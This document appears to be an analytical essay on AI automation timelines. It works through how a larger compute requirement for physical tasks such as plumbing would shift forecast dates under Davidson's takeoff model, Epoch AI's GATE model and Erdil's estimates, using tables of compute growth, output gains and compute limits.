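| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 0.2 |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 0.2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 2.5 |

If the largest training run grows by 2.5 OOMs a year, it would cross a gap of k = 3 OOMs in about 14 months. This delay applies only on the narrow reading of "cognitive", which excludes the control of movement. On the broad reading, AI at the end of this table can already control a plumbing robot, so there is no gap to cross.

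In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) doubts that automating remote work alone could produce such an acceleration. Research on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and AI researchers can't produce much of either through reasoning alone. He gives only about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. He expects rapid growth to start only after AI has automated much of the economy. If he is right, a large amount of unautomated physical work would slow the growth needed to automate that work.

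The 1.25 is rough because it combines the 0.5 from a toy calculation with a speed-up from the full model, which includes more obstacles. In the full model, crossing four OOMs takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. The average with help is therefore 0.8 OOMs a year, and at that rate a k of 3 takes 3.75 years.

### Dates from Davidson's model

In 2023, Davidson published dates comparing his model with Cotra's projection for three requirements. These dates give some idea of how a detailed model's results change with T.

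| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | AI can do 20% of tasks at | Cotra's projection | Davidson's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³³ | 3 | 10³⁰ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 10³³ | 2062 | 2050 |

The dates are best compared within each column, because Cotra's are for transformative AI and Davidson's are for the automation of all cognitive tasks. In Davidson's model, each step of three OOMs adds six years, the same as in the simple formula at 0.5 OOMs a year. In Cotra's projection, the first step adds seven years and the second adds 12, because Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would grow by only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. A physical offset is at the very top of the scale, where this kind of slowdown would add the most years to it.

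These rows don't isolate the effect of k, because the gap widens along with the requirement. From the second row to the third, the requirement for all tasks rises by three OOMs but the requirement for 20% of them rises by only one. AI therefore starts to help with research relatively early, which offsets some of the delay.

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with requirements drawn from a distribution with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP, and repeated them with a median of about 10³¹. The median date for automating all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034. The shift averages just under two years per OOM, but varies widely around that average.

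| Percentile of simulations | Median requirement 10³¹ | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Difference per OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 2027.0 | 2029.6 | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 2028.6 | 2032.7 | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2033.7 | 2043.3 | 1.9 years |
| 80th | 2044.1 | 2070.3 | 5.2 years |

The last column is only approximate because the rows compare percentiles rather than the same simulated world under two requirements. Still, an extra OOM adds about ten times as many years at the 80th percentile as at the 10th. Someone who already expects slow AI progress should therefore expect a much longer delay from a given k than someone who expects fast progress.

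Changes to the model unrelated to physical work can move the date just as much. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account published with the interactive version, gives a median of 2045 instead of 2043, a difference about as large as the effect of one OOM. Davidson also estimated that a faster rate of algorithmic progress, which he thought plausible, would bring the date forward by two to five years. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox found, effective compute would grow by three OOMs in only 2.9 years.

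Another of the model's options, which bears more directly on robots, lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. This moves Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier. He thinks it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. If the hardest physical tasks can't use the extra thinking time, much of the five-year gain disappears, even if physical tasks and other tasks started with the same requirement.

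### Raising the requirement in *GATE*

Epoch AI lists T and the gap fraction among the parameters that matter most in *GATE*, together with the returns to research on hardware and software. In the documentation, Epoch AI promises a sensitivity analysis but doesn't give dates for different values of T. The announcement of *GATE* includes one result about timing, which is that even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Full automation could still come much later. If physical tasks made up 40% of the total, for example, AI could automate most tasks without being able to do any of the physical ones.

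Raising T in *GATE* to add a physical offset also makes the easiest tasks harder, although the offset is meant only for physical tasks. The effective FLOP gap is 55% of the distance between the largest run of early 2025 and T, so raising T by k orders of magnitude (OOMs) widens the gap by 0.55k and raises the point where automation begins by the other 0.45k. With a k of 3, that point moves from 10^30.6 to 10^31.9 FLOP. At 1.2 OOMs a year, AI would start automating new tasks about 13 months later.

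Increasing the gap fraction to about 0.65 leaves the starting point unchanged. AI could then do half of all tasks at 10^34.5 FLOP, compared with 10^35.3 if the user changed only T and 10^33.2 with the original settings. The date of full automation depends on the speed of growth as well as on T, so this choice could affect that date.

In the model, a planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest, so growth is also not a fixed number that the user can divide into k. The planner invests mainly for the value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would direct much of that to AI. Epoch AI reports that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in its simulations is $25 trillion.

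If the last physical tasks are automated later, part of this reward also comes later. The planner discounts the future by 5% a year, so a 2.5-year delay reduces a reward's present value by about 12%, and a 15-year delay reduces it by about half. A large k would probably lead the planner to invest less at first. Compute would then grow more slowly, and full automation would come later than the simple formula implies.

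### When a positive offset brings the date forward

Whether a positive k delays full automation depends on which requirement the forecaster keeps fixed. If T is an estimate for remote work, physical tasks require more than T and the date moves later. If T is an estimate for all work, a positive k puts remote tasks below T. AI then automates remote work and can help with research sooner, which may bring forward the date for everything else.

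In this example, T starts at 10³⁶ FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year. The largest training run of late 2026 is then equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year until AI can do all remote work. After that, it either keeps growing at the same rate or grows 2.5 times as fast.

| Assumption | Remote work finished | Full automation, no speed-up | Full automation, with speed-up |
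| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0, both requirements 10³⁶ | Early 2032 | Early 2032 | Early 2032 |
| k = 3, remote requirement stays at 10³⁶ | Early 2032 | Mid-2034 | Early 2033 |
| k = 3, physical requirement stays at 10³⁶ | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

The same k of 3 can make full automation arrive anywhere from 2.5 years later to 1.5 years earlier. The table probably overstates the 1.5 years, because AI would also speed up some research on the way to 10³⁶ if k were zero. The table's dates are not forecasts, since 10³⁶ could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and growth may not be steady.

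Davidson found the same pattern in his model and treated it as one of his main conclusions. With T fixed, a wider effective FLOP gap brings full automation sooner, because AI needs less training compute before it can speed up its own development. It also lengthens the period between 20% and 100% automation, so physical workers would keep their jobs for longer after the first large wave of automation, but that wave would arrive earlier.

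Part of this result comes from how the model sets the requirements of the easiest tasks. Its code spaces the points of the automation function at fixed multiples of the gap, including the points below 20%. Raising T and the gap by three OOMs each leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged, but raises the requirements above that point and lowers those below it.

| Share of tasks AI can do | T = 10³⁶, gap of 4 OOMs | T = 10³⁹, gap of 7 OOMs |
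| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

A modeller might make this change to represent physical tasks with a k of 3. The code would then lower the compute requirement for the easiest 5% of tasks by about one order of magnitude, even though believing that plumbing takes more compute is no reason to think that drafting an email takes less. This shifts the dates considerably, because the model's investors start spending heavily on AI once it can do 6% of tasks, and the change brings that point forward by about two and a half years.

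A critic of the model rewrote the code so that the compute requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks depend only on the requirement for 20%. With the same k of 3, investors then reacted no earlier than before, and AI took 11 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, compared with about 8.6 in the original code. The original spacing therefore understates how much a positive offset delays full automation when the easy tasks haven't changed.

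The critic objects more broadly that the conclusion holds only if whatever widens the gap changes nothing else in the model. An obstacle to automating the harder tasks could also make it difficult for AI to replace human researchers. The critic widened the gap by three orders of magnitude, made research tasks harder to substitute for one another and removed the option of using more runtime compute in place of training. With T unchanged, these changes together delayed full automation in the model.

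This objection is especially relevant to physical work. If robots improve slowly because real-world experiments take time, chip research may be slow for the same reason. Early automation of remote work would still speed up coding, but it might help much less in a laboratory that has to wait for a factory to make a test chip.

### How unautomated work limits output

AI also speeds up its own development by making the economy larger, which leaves more money for training runs. Physical work that AI can't yet do limits this effect. In a simplified version of Davidson's model without machines or equipment, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by an amount between

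1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

If AI automates 70% of tasks, displaced workers move to the other 30%, which then get 3.3 times as much labour. Output rises 3.3-fold if AI does just enough of the automated tasks to match that increase. Unlimited AI on those tasks can raise output by a further factor of 11, for a total of 37. Output can't rise further because it is limited by the tasks that people still do.

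The benefit is much smaller if AI has automated only remote work. The first two rows of the table use the earlier estimates of the remote share, 34% of tasks and 46% of wages.

| Share of tasks AI has automated | Minimum gain in output | Maximum gain | Maximum if displaced workers can't change tasks | Extra compute from the maximum gain (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | 1.5× | 3.5× | 2.3× | 0.5 |
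| 46% | 1.9× | 6.4× | 3.4× | 0.8 |
| 70% | 3.3× | 37× | 11× | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× | 100× | 3.0 |

The last column assumes that developers spend a constant share of world output on training and that chip prices don't change. Under these assumptions, when k is 3, 37 times as much output pays for only 1.6 of the three OOMs. If AI has automated 34% of tasks, higher output can contribute at most half an OOM.

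The column for workers who can't change tasks may be closer to what would happen at first, since retraining takes time. Its figures come from the same production function that Epoch AI uses in *GATE*. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks raises the total by a factor of 2.25. *GATE*'s default ρ is −0.65, which makes tasks slightly harder to substitute for one another and lowers the 37-fold limit to about 21-fold.

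Research may be less constrained than output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold, compared with the sixfold gain in world output. Better chips and algorithms could therefore do much more than a richer economy to help the largest training run exceed the physical offset. But people still have to build the factories that make the chips and the power stations that supply them. Until robots can do that work, a chip design ten times as good may take years to affect the largest run.

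### Limits on total compute

A large enough k would put the hardest physical tasks beyond any training run the world could carry out. *GATE* limits physical computation to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on using 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off as heat. It also limits algorithmic efficiency, by default to 10,000 times the 2025 level, although one heading in the paper gives 100,000. Maximum effective compute is therefore 2 × 10⁴² or 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP a year.

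A requirement above that amount could in principle still be met, because the model treats training as one continuous run that accumulates compute year after year. But compute stops growing exponentially once it reaches the limit, so each additional OOM of k multiplies the time needed by ten instead of adding a year or two. With the lower figure, a requirement of 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP would take all the world's computing power for ten years, and 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP would take a hundred years.

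With the default T of 10^36.5, the hardest physical task would need more than one year of the world's maximum compute only if k exceeded 5.8. That threshold would rise to 8.3 if physical tasks could use the full bonus for extra runtime compute. The limit therefore doesn't matter for most plausible values of k, though the most pessimistic extrapolation from robot experiments, about +6, would reach it if robots couldn't use the bonus.

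The limit matters much sooner under pessimistic assumptions about technology. *GATE* allows a physical limit as low as 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year and a maximum algorithmic gain of only 50-fold, which together give about 4 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP a year. With these settings and a k of 3, training would take a little over two years of the world's computing power with the full runtime bonus and more than 700 years without it.

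The cost of chips will probably limit computing before the planet gets too hot. At the highest hardware efficiency that *GATE* allows by default, enough chips for 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year would cost $2 quadrillion, or 18 times the world's present annual output. If the world instead spent 10% of its present output on chips every year and, as in the model, 30% of the stock wore out annually, the stock would level off at about $37 trillion. With the best possible chips and algorithms, that stock would supply about 4 × 10⁴⁰ effective FLOP a year.

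That is only 4.1 OOMs above the default T. Automating the 34% of tasks that are remote could raise output at most 3.5-fold, which would increase the margin to 4.6 OOMs. If k is 5 or more, the world might have to spend a much larger share of its output on chips, or wait several years for a single training run to finish. This leaves out the cost of expanding chip production quickly, so the real margin is probably smaller.

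### Separate dates for remote and physical work

If a forecaster gives one date for remote work and another for physical work, rearranging the delay formula gives the k that would explain the difference:

k = growth of effective compute in OOMs a year × years between the two dates

Erdil forecasts a date only for remote work, so his forecast doesn't imply any particular k. His median is about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years of April 2025.

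His method would make a comparison difficult anyway, because it doesn't use a training requirement. He estimates that remote workers around the world earn about $20 trillion a year and asks when AI could bring in that much revenue. NVIDIA's sales would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years if they kept growing exponentially, but he expects growth to slow.

As a check, he estimates that $10 trillion a year could buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second of runtime compute in 20 years, roughly ten times that of all human brains combined. A date for physical work based on the same method would depend on sales and the cost of running robots as well as how hard the work is to learn.

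The missing date can't reliably be taken from another model. *GATE*'s figure of two decades covers most tasks, including physical ones, while Erdil, who helped to create the model, expects remote work alone to take about as long. The two figures are based on different methods and different thresholds for how much work AI must be able to do, so their similarity doesn't show that physical work causes no delay.

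Even two dates from the same person would leave k uncertain. A forecaster might expect AI to finish remote work in 2045 and physical work in 2055. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year in that decade, the implied k is 5. If it grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, k is 12, which is nearly the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing quickly and still puts plumbing ten years behind remote work therefore probably expects something other than training compute to cause most of the delay.

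Collecting data and building robots are the obvious other explanations for the delay. If they account for six of the ten years, and the largest training run can't grow past the compute requirement during those six years, k has to account for only the remaining four. That makes k 2 at the slower rate and 4.8 at the faster one. If compute keeps growing while companies build the robots, the two delays overlap, and the dates are compatible with any k, including zero, that is small enough for the largest run to pass the requirement before the robots are ready.
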